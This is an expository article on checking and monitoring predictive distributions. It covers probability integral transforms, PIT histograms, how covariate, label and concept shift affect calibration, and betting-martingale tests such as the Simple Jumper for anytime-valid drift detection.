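# Monitoring and correcting predictive distributions under covariate shift with probability integral transforms and betting martingales

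## What is a predictive distribution, and how is it checked?

Many statistical and machine-learning models predict a probability distribution instead of a single number. For example, a grid operator's model might predict tomorrow's peak electricity demand as a normal distribution with a mean of 30 gigawatts (GW) and a standard deviation of 2 GW. If demand then peaks at 33 GW, the model's probability of a peak of 33 GW or less was Φ((33 − 30)/2) = Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.933, where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This value is the probability integral transform (PIT) of the outcome, which is the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than the one that occurred.

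A single PIT is weak evidence about whether a model is correct. Even under a perfect model, a peak in the top 7% of the distribution should occur about once in fifteen days. If such peaks occur every third day, the model is wrong about something. This check matters most once a model is in use, because its inputs may drift away from those in its training data. In covariate shift, only the inputs change, and the way outcomes depend on them stays the same. PITs can also be tested by betting. A bettor who makes a lot of money by wagering that they are not uniform has evidence against the model, and the winning wagers show how to correct it. Both methods require knowing how PITs behave when the model is correct.

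### Predictive distributions and their scores

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution that a model gives for an outcome before the outcome is known. Its distribution function F gives the probability F(y) that the outcome is at most y, and for a continuous quantity the distribution usually also has a density f. The trained model that produces the distribution is called the base model because corrections are applied to its output and don't change the model itself. The base model takes an input x, such as the temperature forecast and the day of the week, and the outcome y that belongs to that input is the label. Labels arrive after the prediction, sometimes months later, and in some applications they never arrive.

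Log loss is minus the logarithm of the density that the prediction gave to the actual outcome, −log f(y). The demand forecast has a density of about 0.065 per GW at 33 GW, which makes the log loss 2.74 in natural logarithms. A peak of exactly 30 GW would have cost 1.61. For a normal forecast the loss grows with the square of the distance from the mean, so a freak peak of 40 GW would have cost 14.1, and a few such days can swing a month's average. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, count this lack of robustness against the log loss and offer the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as a sturdier alternative. It compares F with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

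CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score comes in the units of the outcome. It is 1.99 GW for the peak of 33 GW and 8.87 GW for the freak peak of 40 GW, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one value it reduces to the ordinary absolute error.

The log loss and the CRPS are both proper, which means that if outcomes come from a distribution G, no forecast has a smaller expected loss than G. The log loss goes back to Good in 1952, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the CRPS to Matheson and Winkler in 1976.

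A score is hard to interpret on its own, however. A log loss of 2.74 is higher than the 2.11 that the true distribution would average if demand were normal with a standard deviation of 2 GW, but in practice the true distribution is unknown, so the right benchmark is too. PITs have the same benchmark for every model.

### The PIT theorem

If F is continuous and the outcome Y is drawn from F, then F(Y) is uniform on [0, 1]. To prove this, take any p strictly between 0 and 1 and let q be the largest value with F(q) = p, which exists because F is continuous. Since F never decreases, F(Y) ≤ p exactly when Y ≤ q, which has probability F(q) = p. This holds for every such p, so F(Y) is uniform.

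Now let forecasts F₁, F₂, … come one after another, and suppose that each outcome Yₙ comes from the distribution Fₙ stated for it given the past. "The past" takes in all earlier outcomes and inputs, and the current input too. Write Uₙ = Fₙ(Yₙ). Whatever the past was, the proof above applies to Yₙ, so Uₙ is uniform given the past. But the past already fixes U₁, …, Uₙ₋₁, and Uₙ is therefore independent of them. Multiplying step by step gives

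P(U₁ ≤ p₁, …, Uₙ ≤ pₙ) = p₁ × … × pₙ,

which is to say that the PITs are independent and uniform. The outcomes themselves may depend on one another as strongly as they like, and the inputs need not follow any fixed distribution.

If the operator forecasts two days ahead every day, it issues each forecast before seeing the outcome of the previous one. Neighbouring PITs can then depend on each other even if every forecast is right. Gneiting and colleagues note that for ideal forecasts k steps ahead, this dependence reaches back at most k − 1 steps.

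The theorem is old, and sources credit it differently. Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform back at least to Pearson in 1933. Vovk (2021), in *Protected probabilistic regression*, credits the result for sequences to Paul Lévy's 1937 book, where Lévy used it as a foundation for probability theory that did not need Kolmogorov's axioms. Most modern papers cite Rosenblatt (1952), *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, which itself refers to Lévy. Rosenblatt wanted to test goodness of fit in several dimensions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between an observed distribution function and a hypothesised one, has the same null distribution for every continuous hypothesised distribution in one dimension, but not in several. His transform replaces the first coordinate by its distribution function, the second by its conditional distribution function given the first, and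 so on, which turns any such problem into a test of uniformity on a cube. He worried that an experimenter with k coordinates could try all k! orderings and report the result they liked best, but this is less of a concern for forecasts made over time, because they have only one natural order.

Dawid (1984) took the step from goodness of fit to evaluating forecasters in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, which set out the prequential approach. According to Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, the word "prequential" combines "predictive" (or "probabilistic") with "sequential". The approach's central principle is that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed.

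An example in Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* (1999) shows why this is a real restriction. Let every outcome equal 4. One model takes each outcome to be half the previous one plus standard normal noise, and a second takes all outcomes after the first to be independent normals with mean 2 and variance 1. On these data the two models issue identical forecasts throughout. But a significance test based on the size of the latest outcome gives a p-value of 0.00027 under the first model and 0.023 under the second, because the test depends on what each model would have predicted had the data been different. The PITs depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes, so they must be the same for both models. From the second outcome on they equal Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, and their reference distribution is uniform under both models. Dawid and Vovk also extend the result to forecasters with access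 to extra information, such as the inputs of a regression model.

### Reading a PIT histogram

The usual check is to plot the PITs of many outcomes in a histogram with ten or twenty equal bins. Calibration means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, and here it corresponds to a flat histogram. This is called probabilistic calibration. There are several other notions of calibration for continuous outcomes, but *Forecasting* (2020) describes this one as the most common in applications.

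Departures from flatness in a PIT histogram have recognisable shapes. Wu and Griffin (2026) give the formula for these shapes in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*. If outcomes have density g and the model's density is f, the PITs have density g(y)/f(y) at u = F(y). The histogram's bars are therefore high wherever the model assigned too little probability. If the operator's forecast, with mean 30 GW and standard deviation 2 GW, is correct, each of ten equal bins should hold 10% of the PITs.

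- **U shape.** Demand really has a standard deviation of 3 GW, so the forecast is too narrow. The lowest and highest bins each hold 19.6% of the PITs and the two middle bins 6.7% each. The model's central 80% interval covers only 61% of outcomes.
- **Hump.** Demand has a standard deviation of 1 GW, and the forecast is too wide. The outer bins shrink to 0.5% each, and the two middle bins swell to 19.4% each.
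- **Tilt.** Demand has the right spread but a mean of 31 GW, half a standard deviation above the forecast. The lowest bin holds 3.7% and the highest 21.7%.

Some unevenness is due to chance. With 1,000 outcomes, a bar that should contain 100 has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so bars of 85 and 115 are unremarkable. With 100 outcomes, the same bar should contain 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so only large errors stand out.

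The shape of a PIT histogram also doesn't identify the fault with certainty. Gneiting and colleagues consider a forecaster whose spread is right but whose mean is one standard deviation too high on half the days and one standard deviation too low on the other half. When the PITs from all days are pooled, about 20% fall in each outer bin, and the histogram looks almost exactly like the U above. Widening the forecasts would flatten it but leave the errors in the means uncorrected.

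### Outcomes with jumps

The proof requires F to be continuous, but many outcomes are counts or categories. Suppose a model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to zero, one and two power cuts tomorrow. The plain PIT can then only be 0.5, 0.8 or 1, so it is not uniform even if those probabilities are correct.

The remedy is to spread each outcome over the jump that it causes in F. Write F(y−) for the probability of an outcome strictly below y, draw V uniformly from [0, 1], and set

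u = F(y−) + V · (F(y) − F(y−)).

If one power cut occurs, u falls between 0.5 and 0.8, and a draw of V = 0.4 gives u = 0.62. Under a correct model, u lands in this interval with probability 0.3. The interval is 0.3 long and all positions within it are equally likely, so the density is 1 there, as it is in the other two intervals. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) attributes this randomised PIT to Brockwell (2007) and notes that it restores the theorem for any distribution function, continuous or not. Randomising adds some noise, so two analysts with the same data and different random draws get slightly different PITs.

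The same method works for models that produce only samples, such as weather ensembles and diffusion models, and it requires no density or formula for F. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (Wang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2026) defines N as the number of the m samples that lie below the outcome and, if there are no ties, sets u = (N + V)/(m + 1). If seven of nine samples fall below the outcome, u lies between 0.7 and 0.8. If the outcome and the samples are exchangeable, so that every ordering of the ten values is equally likely, then N is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9 and u is exactly uniform.

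### Calibration and resolution

A flat histogram is compatible with a forecast that ignores its input altogether. Gneiting and colleagues built a small simulation to make the point. Each day nature draws a number μ from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1). The number μ stands for everything a forecaster could know about the day. They ran four forecasters over 10,000 days:

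| Forecaster | Distribution stated | Width of central 90% interval | Log loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), at random | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and either N(μ + 1, 1) or N(μ − 1, 1), at random | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) every day | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

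All four PIT histograms were essentially flat. The climatological forecaster passes even though it does not use μ, because outcomes over all days taken together follow N(0, 2). On days with μ = 1, 84% of its PITs exceed one half, and on days with μ = −1 only 16% do. These two kinds of day are equally common, so their errors cancel in the pooled histogram. Splitting the PITs by μ would reveal the fault.

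The climatological forecaster lacks resolution, meaning that its stated distribution does not change with the input, although the distribution of the outcome does. Its forecast is correct for someone who cannot see μ. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) makes the same comparison for weather, where long-run averages and a perfect physical model give equally uniform PITs and differ only in the information they use. The unfocused forecaster's PITs are also exactly uniform, even though, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions*, no body of information exists for which its forecasts would be correct. The PITs of Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised it, are almost uniform, with a distribution function that differs from the diagonal by at most 0.0032. With n outcomes, a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level detects gaps of about 1.36/√n, so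 it would need well over 100,000 outcomes to detect this one.

Proper scores do distinguish the four forecasters. The climatological forecaster's expected log loss is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 higher per day than the ideal forecaster's, and the simulated difference was within 0.01 of that. Gneiting and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a constraint and prefer the sharpest (most concentrated) forecast that meets it. Uniform PITs are necessary for a correct forecast but far from sufficient, and a histogram that is flat because errors cancel across days may not stay flat if the mix of days changes.

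### Looking every day

An operator might check a PIT histogram every morning with a formal test of uniformity and raise an alarm whenever the p-value drops below 0.05. If the model is correct, each test on its own has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. This guarantee holds for a single test on a sample whose size the operator fixed beforehand, so it does not limit the chance of a false alarm over many days of testing to 5%.

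If each day's test used only fresh data and was run at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would pass one half after 14 days and reach 1 − 0.95³⁶⁵, or more than 0.99999999, after a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) likewise warns that someone who checks calibration daily at this level will almost certainly see spurious alarms within a year. The fresh-data calculation overstates how quickly the chance of a false alarm grows when the tests use one growing histogram, because consecutive tests share most of their data and tend to agree.

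A correct model will still eventually fail a test with a fixed threshold if the test is repeated after every outcome. The standardised average of the first n PITs is z = (average − ½) · √(12n). If the model is correct, then for any n chosen in advance, z is close to standard normal and lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The law of the iterated logarithm, which Dawid and Vovk list among their criteria for judging forecasts, describes the whole path of z. It implies that, with probability one, z comes close to √(2 ln ln n) infinitely often. That quantity grows very slowly (it is only 2.3 at a million outcomes) but has no upper limit, so z will eventually cross any fixed threshold, such as 1.96 or 3.

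Dividing the 5% equally among a year's 365 daily tests keeps the chance of any false alarm that year to at most 5%. But each test must then reach a p-value below 0.00014, which makes the monitor slow to detect real problems, and none of the 5% is left for day 366. Betting on the PITs provides a test that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over all days combined, so an operator can check the results whenever she likes and stop when she has seen enough.

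## What does a change in the inputs do to a predictive distribution?

A base model learns from data in one distribution, the source, and then predicts on data from another, the target. The two can differ in several ways, not all of which make the model's forecasts wrong. The effect on the forecasts depends on whether the relation between input and label is the same in both.

### Three kinds of shift

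Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, explains kinds of shift with a doctor who has to tell colds, flu and Covid-19 apart by their symptoms. In a simpler example with numbers, half of a clinic's patients have Covid and half have flu, and 60% of the Covid patients but only 10% of the flu patients have lost their sense of smell. The input is whether the patient can smell, and the label is the disease. By Bayes' rule, a patient who cannot smell has Covid with probability 0.30/0.35 ≈ 0.86, and a patient who can smell has it with probability 0.20/0.65 ≈ 0.31. A good model trained at this clinic would output these two probabilities.

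- **Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs and leaves the distribution of the label given the input as it was. A telephone service starts to send people who have lost their smell to the clinic, and they now make up 80% of its patients. The service selects on the symptom alone, so each of them still has Covid with probability 0.86.
- **Label shift** changes how frequent the labels are and leaves the inputs given the label as they were. The Covid wave recedes until only 10% of patients have it, but both diseases cause the same symptoms as before.
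- **Concept shift** changes the distribution of the label given the input. A new variant arrives that takes away the sense of smell in only 15% of Covid patients.

| Situation | Patients without smell | Covid among them | Covid among the others | Covid overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 35% | 86% | 31% | 50% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 86% | 31% | 75% |
| Label shift | 15% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
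| Concept shift | 12.5% | 60% | 49% | 50% |

The model's two probabilities are still right after the covariate shift but wrong after the other two shifts. The covariate shift raises the share of Covid patients from 50% to 75%, so a change in label frequencies does not prove that label shift has occurred.

Label shift usually changes the distribution of the label given the input too. When it does, as here, it is also a concept shift under the definition above. Vovk separates the two by defining concept shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs given the label, which suits problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. The new variant is a concept shift under both definitions. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) adds joint shift, a general case in which both conditional distributions may change.

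### Why a correct model keeps uniform PITs

Suppose that for every input x the base model's distribution function F(y | x) is the true distribution of the label. For a single fixed x, the PIT theorem gives P(U ≤ p | X = x) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Now let the target inputs follow any distribution Q. Averaging over the inputs gives

P(U ≤ p) = ∫ P(U ≤ p | X = x) dQ(x) = ∫ p dQ(x) = p.

Q no longer appears, so the PITs are uniform whatever the inputs are. By the theorem for sequences, they also remain independent, even if someone picks each input after seeing all earlier outcomes, as long as each outcome still follows F(y | x). In *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, Choi (2026) bases a sequential test on the distribution of the outcome given the input and calls the test "deliberately insensitive to pure covariate shift".

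A model's average score can change even when its PITs stay uniform. Suppose the grid operator's forecasts are correct, with a standard deviation of 2 GW on calm days and 4 GW on stormy ones. The expected log loss is 2.11 on a calm day and 2.81 on a stormy day. If the share of stormy days rises from 10% to 50%, the average loss rises from 2.18 to 2.46. Demand has become harder to predict, but the model's stated probabilities are as accurate as before, so someone who watches only the log loss would wrongly think that the model had deteriorated.

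If the model is wrong for some inputs, the mix of inputs matters. The distribution function of the PITs at input x is G(p | x) = P(U ≤ p | X = x). According to *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026), a model is perfectly calibrated at x if and only if the PITs at x are uniform, which means G(p | x) = p. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) plots G(p | x) against p at individual inputs, and a correct model gives a diagonal line.

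Covariate shift cannot change any of the curves G(p | x), because it changes neither the model nor the distribution of the label given the input. The PITs from all inputs together have the distribution function ∫ G(p | x) dQ(x), a weighted average of the curves, and the shift changes only the weights. If every curve is the diagonal, the PITs are uniform whatever the weights. If the curve at some input is not the diagonal, a target made up entirely of that input would produce non-uniform PITs. The PITs are therefore guaranteed to be uniform under every change of inputs only if the model is correct at every input. A covariate shift changes the distribution of the PITs only when it changes the model's calibration.

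### Two groups with opposite errors

The smallest example of such damage has an input that is either 0 or 1 and an outcome between 0 and 1. The model ignores the input and always predicts the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The true density of the outcome is

- 1 + (y − 0.5) for input 1, which makes high outcomes more likely, and
- 1 − (y − 0.5) for input 0, which makes low outcomes more likely.

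The model's distribution function is F(y) = y, so the PIT equals the outcome and has the same density. If a share s of the inputs equals 1, the density of all PITs together is

s · [1 + (u − 0.5)] + (1 − s) · [1 − (u − 0.5)] = 1 + (2s − 1)(u − 0.5).

With equal groups, s is 0.5 and the density is 1 everywhere, so the PITs are exactly uniform even though the model is wrong for every input. If 80% of the inputs equal 1, the density becomes 1 + 0.6(u − 0.5), which rises from 0.7 at the left end to 1.3 at the right. The mean of the PITs moves from 0.5 to 0.55. In a histogram with ten bins, the lowest bin holds 7.3% of the PITs and the highest 12.7%. This tilt is modest, and the expected value of the standardised average z from the previous section reaches 1.96 only after about 130 outcomes.

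A model that used the true density for each input would pass in both cases. Its distribution function is 0.5y + 0.5y² for input 1 and 1.5y − 0.5y² for input 0. An outcome of 0.8 then has a PIT of 0.72 in the first group and 0.88 in the second. The PITs are uniform within each group, so they are also uniform in any mixture of the groups.

Two other common checks would miss this shift. The uniform density is 1 everywhere, so the model's log loss is exactly 0 on every outcome, both before and after the shift. The true densities would have an average log loss of −0.043 in either group, so the model's shortfall against the truth is also unchanged. But its errors no longer cancel. The model gives outcomes above 0.9 a 10% chance, and they now occur 12.7% of the time.

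The second check is interval coverage. The model's central 80% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and contains 80% of outcomes for every value of s, because the tilt adds as much on one side of the middle as it removes on the other. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the curve of observed coverage at all levels is the distribution function of the folded PIT, |2u − 1|, which measures how far a PIT lies from the middle but not on which side. A model whose predictions are consistently too low can therefore still have central intervals with perfect coverage.

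### Errors that stay hidden

Good calibration on source data can thus rest on errors that cancel, as it did for the climatological forecaster. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (2021) criticizes the standard PIT checks more generally for being insensitive to transformations of the inputs. A model may use only a summary of the input, such as a patient's age group instead of the exact age. If it predicts the correct distribution for each age group, its PITs are uniform. They stay uniform when the age groups change in size, because its prediction for each group is still correct. They need not stay uniform when patients within a group get older, because the model cannot distinguish a patient of 61 from one of 69. The uniform model above is an extreme case that puts all inputs into one group.

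A shift can also make a model worse and leave the cancellation intact. Add a third input, 2, for which the uniform distribution is correct. Let the source contain 10% zeros, 10% ones and 80% twos, and let the target be half zeros and half ones. The model is wrong for a fifth of the source inputs and all of the target inputs, and its average excess log loss grows fivefold, from 0.009 to 0.043. But the errors at 0 and 1 still have equal weight, so the PITs are exactly uniform before and after the shift. No test that uses only the PITs can detect this change, even with unlimited data.

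Inputs outside the training range are the worst case. The source distribution gives them zero probability, so calibration on source data does not measure the model's errors there, and reweighting the source data by a density ratio cannot make up for the missing observations. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. A shift towards young adults is harmless because the training data contain many of them and their risk is lower and less variable, but a shift to patients much older than those in the training data is harmful.

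*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) explains that a model's behavior outside the range of its training data depends on how the model is built. Models built from decision trees give the same answer for everything beyond their last split, and their intervals stop widening. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation continue in a straight line, and no data from that region have trained the variance they predict there. A standard Gaussian process, which predicts by smoothing between training points, returns to the mean and spread it had before fitting. None of these responses depends on the actual outcomes in the new region.

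### Measured losses of calibration

Lawal and colleagues also measured how much models' calibration worsens as the shift gets more severe. They tested 12 methods for producing 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets, with five random seeds each, and tuned every method on source data only. The mildest test used an ordinary random split. In the second, they assigned observations to source or target at random, with a probability that depended on one variable, such as outdoor temperature, so the two sets covered the same range in different proportions. An observation one standard deviation above that variable's mean had an 18% chance of joining the source; one standard deviation below it, the chance was 82%. On five of the datasets this was pure covariate shift, because the selection depended only on an input. In the third test, models trained on one part of the range and predicted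 in another. For example, they predicted a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours after training on the cooler three quarters.

On the random split, the conformal methods, which adjust their intervals on held-out source data, covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. In the second test, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. In the third, the 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. The remaining method, which weights source data by an estimated density ratio, gave no interval for 85% of the inputs.

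A central 95% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT lies between 0.025 and 0.975, so coverage of 40% would mean that 60% of the PITs fall into the two end regions that should hold 5% of them. The averages overstate the harm from covariate shift alone, because two of the seven datasets in the hardest test involve concept shift. One has jet engines with a new type of fault, and the other has air-quality sensors that age and go through their first winter. Coverage can also make a model look better than it is. Some Gaussian processes reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the entire range of the outcome.

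Performance on source data was little help in choosing a method for the hardest test. Tuning's improvement on source data had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with its improvement on that test. The choice of kernel, the function that sets how a Gaussian process smooths, changed coverage by up to 47 percentage points in either direction.

Paulin, Jung and Benczúr (2026), in *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling*, predicted full distributions for the redshifts of galaxies, a measure of their distance, from their brightness and colours. The PITs were almost uniform on 74,557 test galaxies from the same distribution as the training data. The largest gap between their distribution function and the diagonal averaged 0.0042 over four runs, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects uniformity in a sample of that size only when the gap exceeds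 about 0.005. Yet the same kind of model failed on another sample from the same catalogue, in which the inputs had shifted. In the shifted tests, a few redshifts fell where the model's density was zero, and a single such outcome makes the total log loss infinite.

A change in the inputs can also make classifiers miscalibrated. This is usually measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained simple classifiers on the outputs of 16 fixed image encoders and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, the average calibration error on clean images was 0.02. At the third of five levels of cloud, it was 0.25 for encoders trained on everyday photographs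 and 0.44 for those trained on satellite or aerial images. Almost all the classifiers became overconfident. Across four datasets, the encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under this level of cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07). Lehmann and colleagues treat these changes as covariate shift only as long as the label remains recoverable from the image. That is doubtful at the highest level, where cloud covers the whole scene and average accuracy drops to 15%, so the results at moderate levels are better evidence of the effect of covariate shift.

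In the satellite study, temperature scaling and averaging several classifiers did little to offset the loss. Temperature scaling softens or sharpens all of a classifier's probabilities by one factor chosen on clean data, and Ovadia and colleagues had already found in 2019 that it often fails under even moderate shift. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

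Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar trade-off in 420 models and eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new scanner or a different staining protocol in a pathology laboratory. On five of the tasks, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on source data. Some approaches helped, including averaging models and starting from large pretrained ones. Label frequencies also changed in four of the eight tasks, so the results describe mixed shifts more than pure covariate shift.

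In practice, the kind of shift is often unknown. *SteelAgent* (2026) tested nominal 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel on data from a source excluded from the training set, and they covered only 37.6% of outcomes. The new source may have supplied different steels or measured the same steels differently, and we cannot tell which from the coverage alone.

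## How does betting on the transforms become a test?

Imagine a bettor who doubts the grid operator's model and starts with a capital of 1. Before each outcome she chooses a betting function, which is a nonnegative function b on [0, 1] that integrates to one. When she learns the PIT u, her capital changes by the factor b(u), so after n outcomes she has

Sₙ = b₁(u₁) × b₂(u₂) × … × bₙ(uₙ).

She may use everything she knows when she chooses bₙ, including earlier PITs and the current input, but she cannot change bₙ after seeing uₙ. Choosing b(u) = 1 means sitting out the round. With b(u) = 0.5 + u, she bets that demand will tend to be higher than forecast. A PIT of 0.9 then raises her capital by 40%, and a PIT of 0.1 lowers it by 40%.

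### A fair game if the forecasts are right

If the forecasts are right, the next PIT is uniform given the past. The expected factor is then

E[bₙ(Uₙ)] = ∫₀¹ bₙ(u) du = 1,

so whichever function she picks, the bettor expects to have the same capital after the round as before it. A capital process that starts at 1, never goes negative and has no expected gain is a test martingale. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a process rarely becomes large. For any c > 1,

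P(Sₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops betting as soon as her capital reaches c. She does this by choosing b(u) = 1 from then on, so her capital is still a test martingale and its expected value on any day n is still 1. On that day she holds at least c if she has reached c by then, and at least 0 otherwise. The expected value is therefore at least c times the probability of having reached c by day n, so this probability is at most 1/c. Because this bound is the same for every n, the probability of ever reaching c is also at most 1/c.

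For c = 20, an operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if she checks every morning for as long as the model is in use. If she watches three test martingales and acts when any of them reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 3%. The bound does not hold if she tries many betting strategies on the same data and reports the most successful one. But she can divide her capital among several strategies in advance and keep the bound, because an average of test martingales is also a test martingale.

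The capital is also the likelihood ratio of the hypothesis that the PITs have densities b₁, b₂, … to the hypothesis that they are uniform. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes such processes as a generalisation of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald designed in 1943. Wald's test also accepts the null hypothesis, here uniformity, if the ratio falls to a lower limit. A bettor has no such limit, because low capital may only mean that she bet on the wrong departures from uniformity.

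### The Simple Jumper

The guarantee holds for any betting functions, but a useful test also needs functions that make money when the model is wrong. One of the simplest strategies is the Simple Jumper, which *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) introduced as a simplification of an older method called the Sleepy Jumper. All its bets are straight lines,

b(u) = 1 + ε(u − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1.

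The line with ε = 1 makes money on high PITs, the line with ε = −1 makes money on low ones, and ε = 0 means no bet. The capital is in three accounts, C₋₁, C₀ and C₁, with 1/3 in each at the start. The strategy also needs a jumping rate J between 0 and 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a fraction J out of every account and divide the money equally among the three. If C is the total capital, each account then holds (1 − J) times its old amount plus (J/3)C.
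2. When the PIT u arrives, multiply each account by its own factor 1 + ε(u − 0.5).
3. Add up the three accounts to get the new capital.

Here are two rounds with J = 0.01 and PITs of 0.9 and 0.8:

| | C₋₁ | C₀ | C₁ | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 1.0000 |
| After the PIT of 0.9 | 0.2000 | 0.3333 | 0.4667 | 1.0000 |
| After redistribution | 0.2013 | 0.3333 | 0.4653 | 1.0000 |
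| After the PIT of 0.8 | 0.1409 | 0.3333 | 0.6049 | 1.0792 |

Redistribution changes nothing in the first round because the accounts are equal. The factors are 0.6, 1 and 1.4, and the loss in one account cancels the gain in another. In the second round the factors are 0.7, 1 and 1.3. The account that bets on high PITs now has more money than the one that bets on low PITs, so the total grows by 7.9%. The three bets together are always equivalent to a single linear bet with slope (C₁ − C₋₁)/C. The slope is 0 in the first round, 0.264 in the second and 0.43 in the third. The Simple Jumper therefore bets more on high PITs as long as they keep coming.

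Redistribution lets the strategy change direction. Without it, C₋₁ would be almost empty if PITs were high for a year and then became low. With J = 0.01, every account starts each round with at least 1/300 of the total. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, equivalently describes the capital as an average over many imaginary bettors. Each bettor keeps the same slope from one round to the next with probability 1 − J and otherwise draws a new one at random.

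A higher J suits more sudden changes, but the operator rarely knows how sudden a change will be. Vovk therefore recommends the Mean Jumper as safer. It divides the capital equally among Simple Jumpers with different rates, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At J = 1 the accounts are equal again at the start of every round, so the opposite bets always cancel and that quarter of the capital never changes. The Mean Jumper's total capital can thus never fall below a quarter of its starting value, and it is always at least a quarter of what the best of the four Simple Jumpers would have had if it had started with all the capital.

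### How fast capital can grow

The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and over many rounds the average log factor settles near its expected value. Suppose that the PITs are independent with density ρ and that the bettor always uses the function b. Her expected gain in log capital per outcome is

∫ ρ(u) ln b(u) du = ∫ ρ(u) ln ρ(u) du − ∫ ρ(u) ln(ρ(u)/b(u)) du.

The last integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from b, which is never negative and is zero only if b equals ρ. The growth rate is therefore highest when the betting function is the true density of the PITs, and it then equals ∫ ρ ln ρ, the divergence of the PIT distribution from the uniform one. Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, identifies this as the continuous version of Kelly gambling, a classical result about betting on horse races. Vovk (2024), in *An optimality property of the Bayes–Kelly algorithm*, gives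 the same bound for whole sequences, using the joint distribution instead of a single density. A bettor can therefore also profit when each PIT is uniform on its own but the PITs depend on one another.

In the earlier example of two groups with opposite errors, the PITs have density 1 + 0.6(u − 0.5) when 80% of the inputs equal 1. The divergence is about 0.015 nats (units of natural logarithm) per label. A bettor's wealth must grow by ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats to reach 20, so a bettor who uses exactly this density needs about 200 labels. If all inputs equal 1, the divergence rises to 0.043 and she needs about 70. The z test needed about 130 labels in the 80% case, but it is valid for only one look at the data.

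These are averages, and individual runs vary widely. After 200 labels in the 80% case, the ideal bettor's capital is between about 2 and 240 in roughly two-thirds of runs.

Betting too much also slows growth. A bettor who used the right direction but a slope of 1 instead of 0.6 would gain only 0.0076 nats per label and need about 400 labels. The Simple Jumper must find the direction and size of the bet as it goes along, so it will usually be slower than the ideal bettor. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) uses it as an illustration because it is simple, and stresses that it is by no means the optimal choice.

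### Learning the bet from past PITs

Since the best bet is the density of the PITs, a natural strategy is to estimate that density from earlier PITs and bet on the estimate. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk does this with a histogram that divides [0, 1] into B equal bins, and he adds C invented values to each bin to keep the early bets cautious. After n real values, of which nᵢ fell into bin i, the next bet multiplies the capital by (C + nᵢ)/(C + n/B) if the next PIT falls into that bin. With B = C = 10, this factor is 30/20 = 1.5 for a bin that has received 20 of the first 100 values and 15/20 = 0.75 for one that has received five.

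He tried this on 740 employee absence records from a Brazilian courier company. He bet on conformal p-values, which are uniform for exchangeable data just as PITs are for a correct model. The capital ended at 100.5 with the records in their original order and at 0.0084 with them in random order. The evidence appeared only after the 650th record. Different settings raised the final capital to 3,447, so the guarantee applies only if the analyst fixes the settings beforehand.

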